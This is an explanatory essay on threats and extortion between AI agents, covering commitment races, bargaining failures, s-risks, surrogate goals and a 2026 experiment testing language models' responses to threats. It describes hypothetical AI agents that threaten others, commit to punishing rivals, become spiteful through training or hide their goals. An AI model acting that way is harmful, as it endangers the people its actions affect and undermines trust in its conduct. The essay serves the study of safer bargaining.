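# Should AI alignment research prioritise resistance to threats and extortion?

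## Threats against AI systems and the question of research priority

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. A few researchers in and around the field work on the narrower problem of threats made against or by AI systems, and the harm done when those threats are carried out. They want AI agents to have extortion resistance, meaning any property of an agent or its policy that makes threatening it unprofitable or carried-out threats less harmful. Researchers disagree about whether this work should take a significant share of the time and money available for alignment.

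*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) introduces its experiments with agents built on language models through an example. Bob owns a business and leaves some of his decisions to an AI agent. Alice wants him out of the local market, so she tells the agent that unless Bob leaves, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market. If it refuses, Alice may drop the matter, or she may buy the advertisements. In that case she has wasted $100 and Bob's business has a worse reputation, but he is still in the market.

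Bob is the AI agent's principal, the person or group it acts for. The agent makes the decision, and its consequences affect Bob.

### Threats, warnings and offers

A threat is a declared intention to do something harmful, which the threatener would not otherwise want to do, unless the target gives something up. The most important part of this definition is that the threatener would not otherwise want to do it. Alice has no use for the advertisements in themselves. If attacking Bob's business would win her enough customers to repay the $100, she would buy the advertisements whenever Bob stayed, and telling him so would only inform him. Schelling (1980) suggests calling this a "warning" in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on bargaining and deterrence first published in 1960. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call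 them anyway. He is making a threat if he says he will shoot, because he would not otherwise want to do so.

Ordinary offers are harder to separate from threats, because both have the form "I will do this if you do that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion notes that "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or a pharmaceutical company. The usual test compares the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, the normal course of events. Someone who refuses a robber gets hurt, which is worse than the baseline, while someone who turns down a travel salesman goes without a holiday, as they normally would. Bob's case resembles the robbery, since people do not normally pay to damage his reputation. If Alice had offered him $100 to leave, he could have refused and been no worse off.

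Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what counts as normal. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating in return for a service. This is an offer if "normal" means what usually happens, but a threat if it means what ought to happen. An agent designed to treat threats specially has to recognise them, and Tobias Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, considers it quite difficult to tell threats from trade that benefits both sides. Payoffs alone are not enough to distinguish the two. According to the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion and bargaining over gains from trade have an equivalent payoff structure, since the two sides in effect negotiate a price for the threatener's restraint.

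Once Bob's agent has refused, Alice gains nothing by spending the $100, and the agent can work this out in advance. She therefore needs a credible commitment, which binds her future behaviour in a way that others can verify and so believe. Schelling describes several ways to make one. A threatener can stake a reputation on following through, sign a contract with a third party, or delegate the threat to someone who is paid only for carrying it out and loses nothing else by doing so. Alice might leave irrevocable instructions with an advertising firm to run the advertisements if the agent refuses. If the agent believes she has done this and gives in, the advertisements never run.

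But targets can also commit themselves, by making it impossible or very damaging to themselves to give in. If Alice and Bob's agent each commit before noticing that the other has, the advertisements run and neither side gains. This is a bargaining failure, meaning an outcome, such as war or a carried-out threat, that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached. Here, they could have agreed that Alice would not run the advertisements, which would have saved her money and protected Bob's reputation.

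### From advertisements to s-risks

The worry is that the same kind of failure could occur between far more powerful parties. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, expects that the losses from failed bargaining may increase massively with the capabilities of those involved. He also expects AI to change what parties can commit to, because AI systems may be able to modify themselves and check one another's internal workings. Baumann argues that if an AI system serves human preferences, an extortionist has a reason to threaten whatever violates those preferences most effectively, such as killing people.

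The extreme case is an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research charity in London, believes that s-risks in which agents cause suffering deliberately are among the largest in expectation, meaning when their size is weighted by their probability. CLR presents this as its current belief in an overview of its work. It does not give the full argument about catastrophic conflict between AI systems there, and it notes that some very smart people disagree.

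How much an s-risk matters compared with other disasters depends partly on ethics. Suffering-focused views give special or greater moral weight to preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, and someone who holds such a view may well rank an s-risk above human extinction. People who don't hold such a view can share the concern, because CLR argues that conflict between AI systems could also destroy civilisation, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of its potential. But CLR concedes that the case for its work is clearer on a suffering-focused view.

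An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. Bob's agent can be fully intent-aligned and still end up in a ruinous standoff with Alice's. CLR lists causes of conflict that can operate between agents loyal to their principals, including uncertainty about the other side's resolve and commitments that turn out to be incompatible. If agents enjoy harming others or have no interest in finding an agreement, the fault may well lie in alignment. Much of the disagreement over priorities depends on the idea of an aligned successor, a later, more capable AI that shares or serves its makers' aims and to which they could leave the problems they did not solve.

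### How the idea developed

The study of threats as a problem in strategy is a product of the Cold War. Daniel Ellsberg gave the lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* in March 1959, and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reprinted it nine years later (Ellsberg 1968). It describes a game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the answer or punish. Punishing also harms the threatener, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg described four ways round this problem. The threatener can commit himself irrevocably to punishing, stake something he will lose if he doesn't punish, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg's example of the last is Hitler, whom he considered actually irrational.

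Schelling's book, published the following year, showed that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. A driver can get his way by threatening to smash his new car into someone's old one, provided the other driver believes him. Schelling also described early forms of extortion resistance for people and states. A target can act before the threat is made, visibly share the risk with others, or become impossible to reach. A racketeer, for example, cannot sell protection to someone he can never find at home.

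Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) brought the subject to AI. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld, then working there, proposed in unpublished work in 2016 what Baumann called "surrogate goals" in his 2017 essay. A surrogate goal is added to an AI agent so that threats target something its principal does not care about. Baumann's example was preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea. Baumann cautioned that a surrogate goal might make a carried-out threat harmless, but the target could still lose resources by giving in.

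Jesse Clifton's agenda for CLR, published in January 2020, grouped extortion with war and arms races as "cooperation failures". Clifton drew on the political scientist James Fearon, who had asked in 1995 why rational states fight when fighting harms both sides. Fearon answered that they may be unable to commit credibly to a settlement, that each may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or that they cannot divide what they are fighting over. Clifton saw carried-out threats as similarly wasteful, because the threatener uses resources to cause the harm and sometimes risks retaliation or legal action. Surrogate goals, which he called a little-discussed proposal, were only one part of the agenda, which also covered topics ranging from the distribution of power among AI developers to the behaviour of humans who oversee AI systems.

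The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since narrowed its focus, and its *Research* page lists two main agendas. The first is on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Surrogate goals are a special case of SPIs. The second is on "model personas", the characters that language models take on, including malicious ones. CLR says the 2020 agenda still influences the work on SPIs in particular.

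### The organisations

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) started in July 2013, staffed entirely by volunteers. It began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, and moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021, according to its *Transparency* page. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of helping others. CLR gets its money from individuals and funders such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

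Baumann and the writer Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a think tank that became an organisation in 2020. On its *About us* page, CRS commits to counting suffering equally regardless of who experiences it or when, including the suffering of wild animals and any artificial beings that turn out to be sentient. Its main priority is s-risks, and it also develops suffering-focused ethics, the subject of a book by Vinding. CRS warns that efforts to reduce suffering could cause more harm than they prevent.

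Few people work on these questions, and many of them are connected. Baumann published his essay on CLR's blog before he helped to start CRS. Oesterheld, Clifton and Maxime Riché, who have all worked on these questions with CLR, helped write the paper on the 2026 experiments. Much of the published case for this research therefore comes from people who do it. That is no reason to dismiss the case, but it is worth remembering when they describe how important and neglected the research is.

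### The dispute over priority

Supporters of this work argue that if powerful AI systems come to bargain with one another over things that matter, a single threat, if carried out, could do more harm than any past war. Intelligence alone may not prevent this, because two very capable agents can still misjudge each other's resolve or commit themselves to incompatible demands. Yet hardly anyone is working on the problem. CLR found very little technical research outside CLR itself on preventing the kinds of misalignment that lead to large amounts of suffering. It also found very little, relative to alignment as a whole, on failures of cooperation between systems that are each aligned to their principals, though interest in that topic was growing. Supporters therefore think a handful of additional researchers could make a real difference.

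Sceptics can accept that a carried-out threat would be terrible and still want research effort to go elsewhere. They can argue that people with intelligent, aligned AI assistants will be far better placed than today's researchers to design systems that bargain safely, and that very intelligent systems will have strong reasons to learn to cooperate because conflict harms them too, so today's researchers should get alignment right and leave bargaining to their successors. CLR accepts much of this, including that superintelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, but replies that some decisions may come too early for successors to help.

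Another objection is that the subject is too speculative to work on now. Nobody knows what the AI systems will look like, who will control them or what they will be able to commit to. Baumann himself wrote that a good understanding of threats among many agents was still missing, and CLR has said that people do not understand surrogate goals well enough to judge confidently how promising they are. Many researchers also think disaster is more likely to come from an AI that does not care about people. Such a system might kill everyone, but it would have no obvious motive to make anyone suffer.

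The usual way to compare problems like these is by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much better things would go if the problem disappeared, allowing for the chance that it never arises. Suffering-focused ethics affects this judgement because it gives more weight to the worst outcomes. Tractability is how far additional work would reduce the problem. Neglectedness is how little work others are already doing, and it matters because the first people to study a problem can usually take the most promising ideas, leaving weaker ones for those who come later.

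Tractability is the hardest of these to judge. CLR offers the simple argument that avoiding catastrophic conflict should be easier than avoiding it and also getting everything else people want from AI. It then gives two reasons for doubt. First, the best way to avoid conflict may be to work on the general problems of alignment and cooperation anyway. Second, preventing conflict in cases where alignment has already failed may be harder than preventing the failure.

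These tests are meant to guide marginal effort, such as where the next researcher or dollar should go. Someone can believe that indifferent AI is a much greater danger than extortion and still assign the next researcher to extortion, if so many people already study indifferent AI that one more would add little. But neglect alone does not justify more work on a problem, because a field may be empty when nobody can yet do anything useful in it. Adding a tenth researcher on threats might also be an excellent investment even if adding a thousandth would be a poor one, so it takes a stronger argument to show that the subject deserves a significant share of alignment resources than to show that somebody should work on it.

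## How a threat can end in harm that neither side wanted

If Alice runs her advertisements, both she and Bob end up worse off than if she had let the matter drop. People sometimes reach such outcomes by mistake, but two very capable AI agents ought to foresee them and settle beforehand. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers how bargaining could still fail between AGIs (AI systems whose general abilities at least match a person's) that always choose the action with the best expected result by their own standards. He calls this the inefficiency puzzle.

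Clifton argues that, except in a few implausible cases, a threat ends in harm that neither side wanted only if the agents keep relevant information private, cannot bind themselves to a peaceful settlement, or fail to coordinate, for example by making commitments that clash. Fearon's account of war and the online textbook AI Safety Book both include the first two causes. Clashing commitments deserve particular attention with AI because better technology does not necessarily prevent them.

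### Private information and settlements that don't hold

Some invented figures show how private information can lead to harm. Suppose Bob's place in the market is worth $1,000, to him or to Alice, and the advertisements would do $1,500 of damage to his reputation, which he also needs in other towns. Alice has left irrevocable instructions with her advertising firm to run them if Bob refuses. Bob's agent cannot check this and thinks there is an even chance that she is bluffing. It therefore expects refusing to cost Bob $750 on average, while giving in would cost him $1,000 for certain. The agent refuses, which is the right choice given what it knows, but the advertisements run and Bob loses $1,500.

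Alice may have made the right choice too, because a threat that costs little to carry out can be worth making even if it usually fails. She did not know how stubborn the agent would be. If it gives in with probability p, her threat earns her an average of $1,000 × p − $100 × (1 − p), which is above zero whenever p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. With a one-in-five chance of success, she gains $120 on average, even though she would pay for the advertisements four times out of five.

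The harm would not have happened if each side had known the other's position. Alice would not have threatened an agent that was certain to refuse, and the agent would have given in to a threat that was certain to be carried out. But telling each other is not enough, because a bluffing Alice would also claim to be committed, and an agent about to give in would also claim that it never does. Proof would help, but providing it can be dangerous. A country that reveals a secret weapon to prove its strength may teach its enemy how to defeat it.

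Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if neither can commit to a settlement. In one of Clifton's examples, Country A expects Country B to become much more powerful. B would be willing to promise to limit its power or compensate A, but A could not enforce the promise later, so it may attack while it still can. In another, two countries want a holy site that they cannot divide. They could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result. The same problem arises in extortion. If Alice could repeat her threat next month, Bob gains little by paying now, so his agent may refuse a demand that it would have met if one payment ended the threat permanently.

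### Stronger contracts and stronger threats

AI systems may be much better than people at solving both problems. Clifton suggests that an AI could make copies of itself and let the other side inspect them until it understood what commitments were in place. If full disclosure would expose a weakness, the copies could inspect one another and report only what the two sides needed to reach a bargain. The two AIs could make a treaty binding by jointly building a successor whose goal was to carry it out. Clifton argues that agents with these abilities always have a peaceful arrangement that neither would gain by departing from.

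Alice could use the same technology to prove that her advertisements will run. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, describes commitment as a natural solution to problems of trust. But it warns that commitment may also make threats credible, which would help extortionists and could encourage brinkmanship. It adds that an agent could use commitments to shift risks and costs onto others.

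Making threats more credible can reduce harm or increase it. If targets believed every threat completely and gave in, nobody would have to carry one out, although extortionists would grow rich. But a partial improvement in credibility can be worse than none, because, as Clifton points out, it could embolden agents to commit to threats more often and so increase the total losses from conflict. In Alice's example, if Bob's agent gives in only 5% of the time, her threat would lose her $45 on average, so she never makes it. If better proof of her commitment raises that to 20%, the threat becomes profitable, so she makes it, and the advertisements run in the 80% of cases in which Bob's agent refuses.

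### Demands that clash

Proof of a commitment is also of little use if it arrives after the other side has committed itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs are bargaining over a resource, and each can build a successor that is bound to demand 60% of it. Verifying what the other has done takes time, and each AI builds its successor during the delay. Each then learns that the other's successor will also insist on 60%. The demands add up to 120% of the resource, and neither successor can lower its own.

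Demanding 60% could have been reasonable. Suppose a clash destroys the whole resource, while proposing an equal split guarantees an AI half of it. Demanding 60% is worth 0.6 × p on average, where p is the chance that the other side will accept 40%, so it is better than proposing an equal split if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. Two AIs that are each 90% confident that the other will accept 40% will both demand 60%, and both will get nothing. The only private information here is each AI's decision, which the other has not yet seen. Knowing each other's goals perfectly would not help unless they could also predict each other's decisions.

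To avoid conflict, each AI could demand 60% but back down if it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. CLR explains why an AI might reject this policy. If the other side learns of it before choosing its own demand, it can demand 90%, and the first AI will verify the clash, withdraw its demand and be left with 10%. Being known to back down gives others a reason to make clashing demands, so each AI may decide that an unconditional demand is safer. Any better solution has to avoid rewarding the side that asks for more.

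### The race to commit

If the two AIs could watch each other continuously, one would see the other's commitment in time to adapt to it, but would then have to accept 40%. This gives both a reason to commit early, and Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this incentive could lead to disaster.

Kokotajlo's essay is about agents that choose only by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they treat someone else's credible threat as a fact and adapt to it, unless they are worried enough about their reputation. When two such agents meet, whoever commits first can control much of what the other does. In the game of Chicken, for example, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who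 swerves loses, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

An agent comes first in this race by committing before it learns what the other side has done, even if the other side committed earlier, because agents adapt to the commitments they know about. Two agents can both come first in this sense, like two drivers in a game of chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. The pressure to commit early also pushes agents to commit before they have thought much, so their commitments are likely to be worse than those they would have chosen later.

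In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs that are only trying to protect themselves think briefly about game theory, and each modifies itself to punish anyone who bullies it. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which divides gains so as to maximise the product of what the two sides gain. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Both are respectable definitions of a fair deal, but they often recommend different divisions. When the AIs meet many years later, each treats the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they are locked into war.

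Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents will tend to commit earlier than is good for them. He accepts that they would weigh the advantage of committing early against the advantage of learning more first. But each agent benefits individually from moving sooner, even though they would all benefit if everyone waited. He hopes that an AI that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for too many other bad arguments to ever become dangerous, but he would not count on it.

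How early an agent would commit depends on how much it expects to gain by going first and how much it fears a clash. Kokotajlo describes the incentive to commit early but estimates neither quantity. He called his claims vaguely stated and weakly held, and was not certain that the problem was a big one. But he also wrote that he would not be surprised if solving bargaining mattered even more than aligning AI with human values, because the stakes are so high.

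### When the threatened harm is suffering

A threatener chooses a harm for its effect on the target, whereas a war between AIs could destroy a great deal without causing much suffering. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine one person who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and another who doesn't care. The indifferent one can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless the other hands over resources. A threatener is likely to threaten suffering when the target minds it very much, the threatener doesn't, and causing it takes few resources.

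An AI that faithfully serves humane people would be a target of this kind. Nobody would gain anything by threatening to hurt people if the only other powerful AI cared only about making paperclips. Kokotajlo concludes that if an AI with human values ended up fighting agents with other values, people might wish they had built the paperclip maker instead.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called prolonged suffering "quite unlikely" in an interview quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. He reasoned that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently. This is a good reason to expect little suffering from an AI that wants people out of its way. It does not apply to an AI that wants concessions from another AI that cares about people, since the first AI may find suffering useful as leverage. But that scenario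 is much more specific than an AI takeover, because it requires at least two powerful agents, one of which cares about suffering.

Some agents might also be more willing than others to carry out a threat. Clifton thinks an AI is unlikely to be purely spiteful, that is, to act as though its goal were to make another agent as badly off as possible. Milder spite could arise in training if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, because an agent can then improve its rank by accepting a small loss to cause a bigger one. An agent that became spiteful in this way would place some value on harming its target, so it would lose less by carrying out a threat, and others would have more reason to believe that it would. An agent with enough spite would want to do the harm anyway, so its threats would be what Schelling called warnings.

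### What carried-out threats could cost

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people without suffering-focused views also need to worry about harm from threats. They start from the idea that groups with very different values might each get most of what they want through trade. People who love nature could keep the Earth, for example, while people who want as much happiness as possible could settle distant galaxies. Forethought considers this kind of compromise the most likely route to a very good future. But groups that can trade can also threaten one another, by committing themselves to produce whatever the others consider worst.

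Carrying out threats could destroy much of the future's value even if it uses few resources. Suppose a share s of all resources goes into carrying out threats and the rest goes into good things, and each unit spent on threats does k times as much harm as it could have done good. The future is then worth (1 − s) − k × s, where 1 is its value without threats. If k is 1, the future keeps 98% of its value when s is 1%, and 20% when s is 40%. If s is 1% but k is 50, the future loses about half its value, and if k is 99 it loses all of it.

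Suffering-focused ethics is one reason to choose a high value for k, and Moorhouse and MacAskill give others. Some terrible things may take fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them. On some moral views, there is also a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad it can be, and good things cannot cancel out bad ones. Someone who rejects all these reasons should still worry if threats could consume a large share of resources, because most of the value would be lost even with k at 1.

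The argument is therefore independent of suffering-focused ethics, but it holds only if the share of resources involved is large, or if the harms are unusually bad or take unusually few resources to cause. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not estimate the share. They say they have not looked into threats in much depth and that there is very little public writing on the subject. In a shorter summary, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill writes that threats might be quite hard to prevent and could leave the future worse than nothing.

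Some of the loss would occur even if nobody carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the best moral views may be less willing to threaten others. If so, they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. A legal system might prevent this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every group would agree to one or that it would last.

### How likely is it?

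Published surveys of AI risk give estimates for related dangers but not for threats that AI systems carry out against each other. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) went to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. Respondents assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and estimated how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios, including war, was between 10% and 12.5%.

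The war in that survey was between humans and made worse by developments in AI. Extortion between AI systems was not a named scenario. It could have been among the "other scenarios", which had the highest median, 20%, but most of those that respondents described had never been written up in public. The percentages also assume that a catastrophe happens, so they don't measure how likely one is. The researchers' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0, for answers chosen at random, to 6, for the certainty one has about a fair die.

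Riché, who worked on the 2026 experiments with surrogate goals, tried to use these answers to set priorities. In a comment on the survey, he calculated that improving cooperation might be only half as important as solving the hard version of the alignment problem. Clarke doubted that the data could support this, because the respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and a single line of work, such as improving cooperation, could make several scenarios less likely.

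A larger and more recent study has the same limitation. Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Over three rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. For several of the risks, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe by September 2030 at 10% or more, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. But a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than an s-risk, and the 24 categories are much broader than extortion.

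All of these figures record informed opinion. Nobody can check them against past conflicts between powerful AI systems, because there have been none. They show that many experts take severe AI risks seriously, but they neither support nor rule out a particular probability that threats will be carried out. The case for expecting this to happen rests mainly on theory, as does much of the case against.

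### Reasons to expect few carried-out threats

One sceptical argument draws on examples from the natural world. According to the essay *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, power-seeking agents with conflicting goals very often end up helping, avoiding or ignoring one another, and there is no reason to expect humans and AGI to be different. These examples are good evidence that conflicting goals alone rarely lead to catastrophe, but weaker evidence about agents that can make irrevocable commitments and prove they have made them, which animals cannot do.

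Kokotajlo considers a similar objection, that threats and costly fights are rare in human society today. He replies that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its own code, that some AIs may be hard to retaliate against, and that concern for reputation may restrain them less than it restrains people. He also notes that people do make brutal threats, especially where no authority governs them. Threats may be rare today largely because of police and courts, and it is unclear what would play that role among AI systems.

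Better information will probably make conflicts that arise from private information rarer in the long run, but Clifton gives several reasons why this may not happen soon enough. AI systems might become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. Even if they could make themselves more transparent, they might not have time to do so while rivals were catching up. Some agents may also be so complex that others could learn how willing they are to fight only by running computationally demanding simulations of them. Better information also does not solve the 60% problem as long as agents must sometimes commit before they know what others have committed to.

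If a single AI, or a single group with AI, came to dominate the world, it would have no rivals to threaten it. This objection is strong because most of the scenarios in this literature need several powerful agents, so anyone who expects one of them to win quickly and completely has much less reason to worry about threats. The objection is weaker for the period before anyone has won. Rivals who see one side pulling ahead are in the position of Country A. They have a reason to attack or threaten while they still can, and the leader may be unable to make a believable promise to treat them well afterwards. Dominance would also be an extreme concentration of power, which Forethought counts among the main obstacles to a good future.

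The last objection is that a reputation for refusing could prevent threats altogether, because if p is zero in Alice's calculation, her threat can only lose her $100. Researchers have proposed policies of refusal as one remedy. But this works only if Alice firmly believes, before she commits herself, that the agent will refuse. At these stakes, a 10% chance that it will give in is enough to make the threat worthwhile. Both sides also have to agree on what counts as a threat. Kokotajlo's two AIs had each resolved to resist bullying, and they went to war because they defined it differently.

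## Surrogate goals: redirecting a threat to something harmless

People who propose surrogate goals accept that some threats will still be made and refused, and they try to make the outcome harmless.

Before Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements, Bob gives his agent the additional goal of preventing her from burning her own money. He instructs the agent to mind $100 in burnt banknotes exactly as much as $100 spent on attacking him. Alice can now threaten to burn $100 unless Bob leaves. Carrying out this threat would cost her as much as running the advertisements, and the agent is just as likely to give in to it. Oesterheld and colleagues call the threat to burn money the surrogate threat and the threat to run advertisements the default threat.

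If the agent gives in, Bob leaves the market, as he would have without the surrogate goal. If it refuses, Alice burns her $100, and Bob keeps his place in the market and his reputation. Neither side is worse off, so surrogate goals count as safe Pareto improvements.

Alice loses nothing by the switch because she has no use for the advertisements in themselves. Surrogate goals don't help against what Schelling called warnings, because someone who wants to do the harm anyway would not accept a substitute.

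### A worked example

These figures are illustrative and differ from the earlier ones. Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $80 and gain Alice $80. The advertisements would cost Alice $100 and do $300 of damage to Bob. The agent gives in to threats like this 70% of the time, and Alice always carries out the threat when it refuses.

Without a surrogate goal, Bob's expected loss is 0.7 × $80 + 0.3 × $300 = $146. Alice expects to gain 0.7 × $80 − 0.3 × $100 = $26, so the threat is worth making. With a surrogate goal, her calculation stays the same, since burning $100 costs her as much as spending it. But Bob's expected loss falls to 0.7 × $80 = $56, because refusing no longer costs him anything.

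| Alice's threat | Chance that the agent gives in | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run advertisements | 70% | $26 | $146 |
| Burn $100 | 70% | $26 | $56 |
| Burn $100 | 50% | −$10 | $40 |

The last row shows why Bob may be tempted to have the agent refuse more often when Alice threatens to burn money. Refusing is now free for him, while giving in still costs $80. If the agent gave in only half the time and Alice kept making the same threat, his expected loss would fall to $40. But Alice would expect to lose $10 by threatening to burn money, while threatening to run advertisements would still earn her $26. She would go back to that threat, and Bob's expected loss would return to $146.

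Alice would go back to threatening to run the advertisements if the substitute earned her any less, even if it were still profitable. If the agent gave in 60% of the time, threatening to burn money would earn her $8, compared with $26 for the advertisement threat. Each percentage point drop in how often the agent gives in to the substitute costs her $1.80. The agent therefore has to care about the burnt money as much as it cares about the harm to Bob, even though Bob doesn't care about the money at all.

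If the agent cares exactly equally about both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer either and might still choose the advertisements. To avoid this, Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. If it gave in to advertisements 69% of the time, they would earn Alice $24.20, and threatening to burn money would be the better choice for her. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this option but point out that a threatener who ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, would then face an agent that responds to ordinary threats differently than Bob would have wanted.

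The other option is to make the substitute slightly cheaper for Alice, for instance by having the agent treat a threat to burn $99 in banknotes like a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda includes this in its definition of a "concession-equivalent" policy. Under such a policy, the agent is equally likely to give in to either threat when both are equally credible and the original costs the threatener a fixed multiple of what the substitute costs. A multiple just above 1 is enough to make Alice switch. The agent doesn't need a new desire under this definition, but it must respond to threats as though it had one.

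Bob could instead try to make threats against him unprofitable, which would also save him the remaining $56. Baumann argues that this is risky because threateners lose by such a change. They therefore have a reason to punish it as a deterrent, and they would aim the punishment at what the target originally cared about. A change that leaves threats exactly as attractive as before, which he calls "threatener-neutral", gives them no such reason. It also spares Bob from having to guess how much Alice could have extracted from him, as he would if he paid her in advance to leave him alone.

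### Convincing the threatener

All of this assumes Alice believes that Bob's agent has the surrogate goal. Suppose it does, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob is lying, in which case the agent would never give in to a threat to burn money. She then expects the agent to give in 63% of the time instead of 70%. Threatening to burn $100 would earn her $13.40 on average, about half of what she expects to earn from the advertisements.

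Bob could offset Alice's 10% doubt with a larger discount. She prefers the substitute once it costs her less than about $66. But the discount also makes extortion more attractive. If carrying out a threat costs $100, threatening an agent that gives in half the time loses the threatener $10 on average. At $66, a threatener who fully believed in the surrogate goal would gain $7 on average.

Alice may also know things about her own costs that Bob does not. If a friend at the advertising firm offers her the campaign for $60, the original threat is worth $38 to her and the substitute only $26. She will then threaten to run the advertisements, however firmly she believes that Bob has the surrogate goal. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies this kind of private information as one of two main obstacles. The simplest remedy is again to make the substitute cheaper, but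 Bob then has to weigh the better chance of deflecting a threat against a worse bargaining position.

Two further papers, both by Baumann (2019), treat this problem mathematically. *Surrogate goals and private information* models a threatener who privately knows what she would lose by carrying out each threat, including through damage to her reputation and the reactions of third parties. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* models two sides who are unsure about each other but know how unsure the other is. Baumann treats both problems as separate from credibility, and a solution to one may not help with the others.

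The second obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* is a conflict between credibility and usefulness. People often learn what others value by watching what they do. An agent that spends years protecting Bob's reputation gives Alice good evidence that it cares about his reputation. But Bob doesn't want it to spend his money on preventing banknote fires, so she gets no evidence that it cares about the surrogate goal. It could waste a little money on the goal to show her that it cares, but this would use up some of the benefit.

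Baumann hopes that developers will find other kinds of proof, for instance by building AI systems whose goals are visible to everyone. A threatener might also be able to simulate the agent faithfully and see how it responds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes interpretability tools, which reveal a model's internal workings, among the ways AIs might develop to make commitments verifiable. Surrogate goals depend heavily on these hoped-for technologies.

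Baumann suggests announcing a surrogate goal before adopting it, or building it into an AI system from the start. An agent that already has the goal has a reason to hide it, since anyone who knows that it dreads burnt banknotes can threaten it with them. If Alice wrongly takes a real surrogate goal for a trick, she will threaten the original goal, and the agent will respond as it would have without the surrogate goal, leaving Bob no better or worse off.

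### An experiment with language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published the first experiment on surrogate goals that they knew of. They tested one part of the proposal, whether a language model could learn to respond to a threat to burn money in the same way as it responds to an ordinary threat.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, drafted the 101 scenarios, and people then checked them twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner called David buy an expensive listing in its directory. In the default version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would have cost it. Each scenario also has a control version with a pointless threat, such as spending the same amount on baking pineapple pizzas. A model that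 gives in to the threat to burn money for the right reason should still ignore the threat to bake pizzas.

The researchers collected 20 answers for each scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. In their first trials, they were surprised that some models seemed inclined never to give in to any threat. This would have made the test trivial, because a model that always refuses already treats every threat alike. They were also surprised that models often gave in to pointless threats, and that even strong models did so as often as they gave in to real ones.

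The researchers suspect that this comes from the models' training text. When someone in a story threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves of bread, the author usually has a reason for it, and the victim probably does mind. Whatever the cause, a model that gives in to threats about pizzas is easy to exploit, with or without a surrogate goal. The researchers addressed both problems with long instructions that included examples of threats to ignore and threats to take seriously. Their results therefore describe models that had already been told how to respond to threats.

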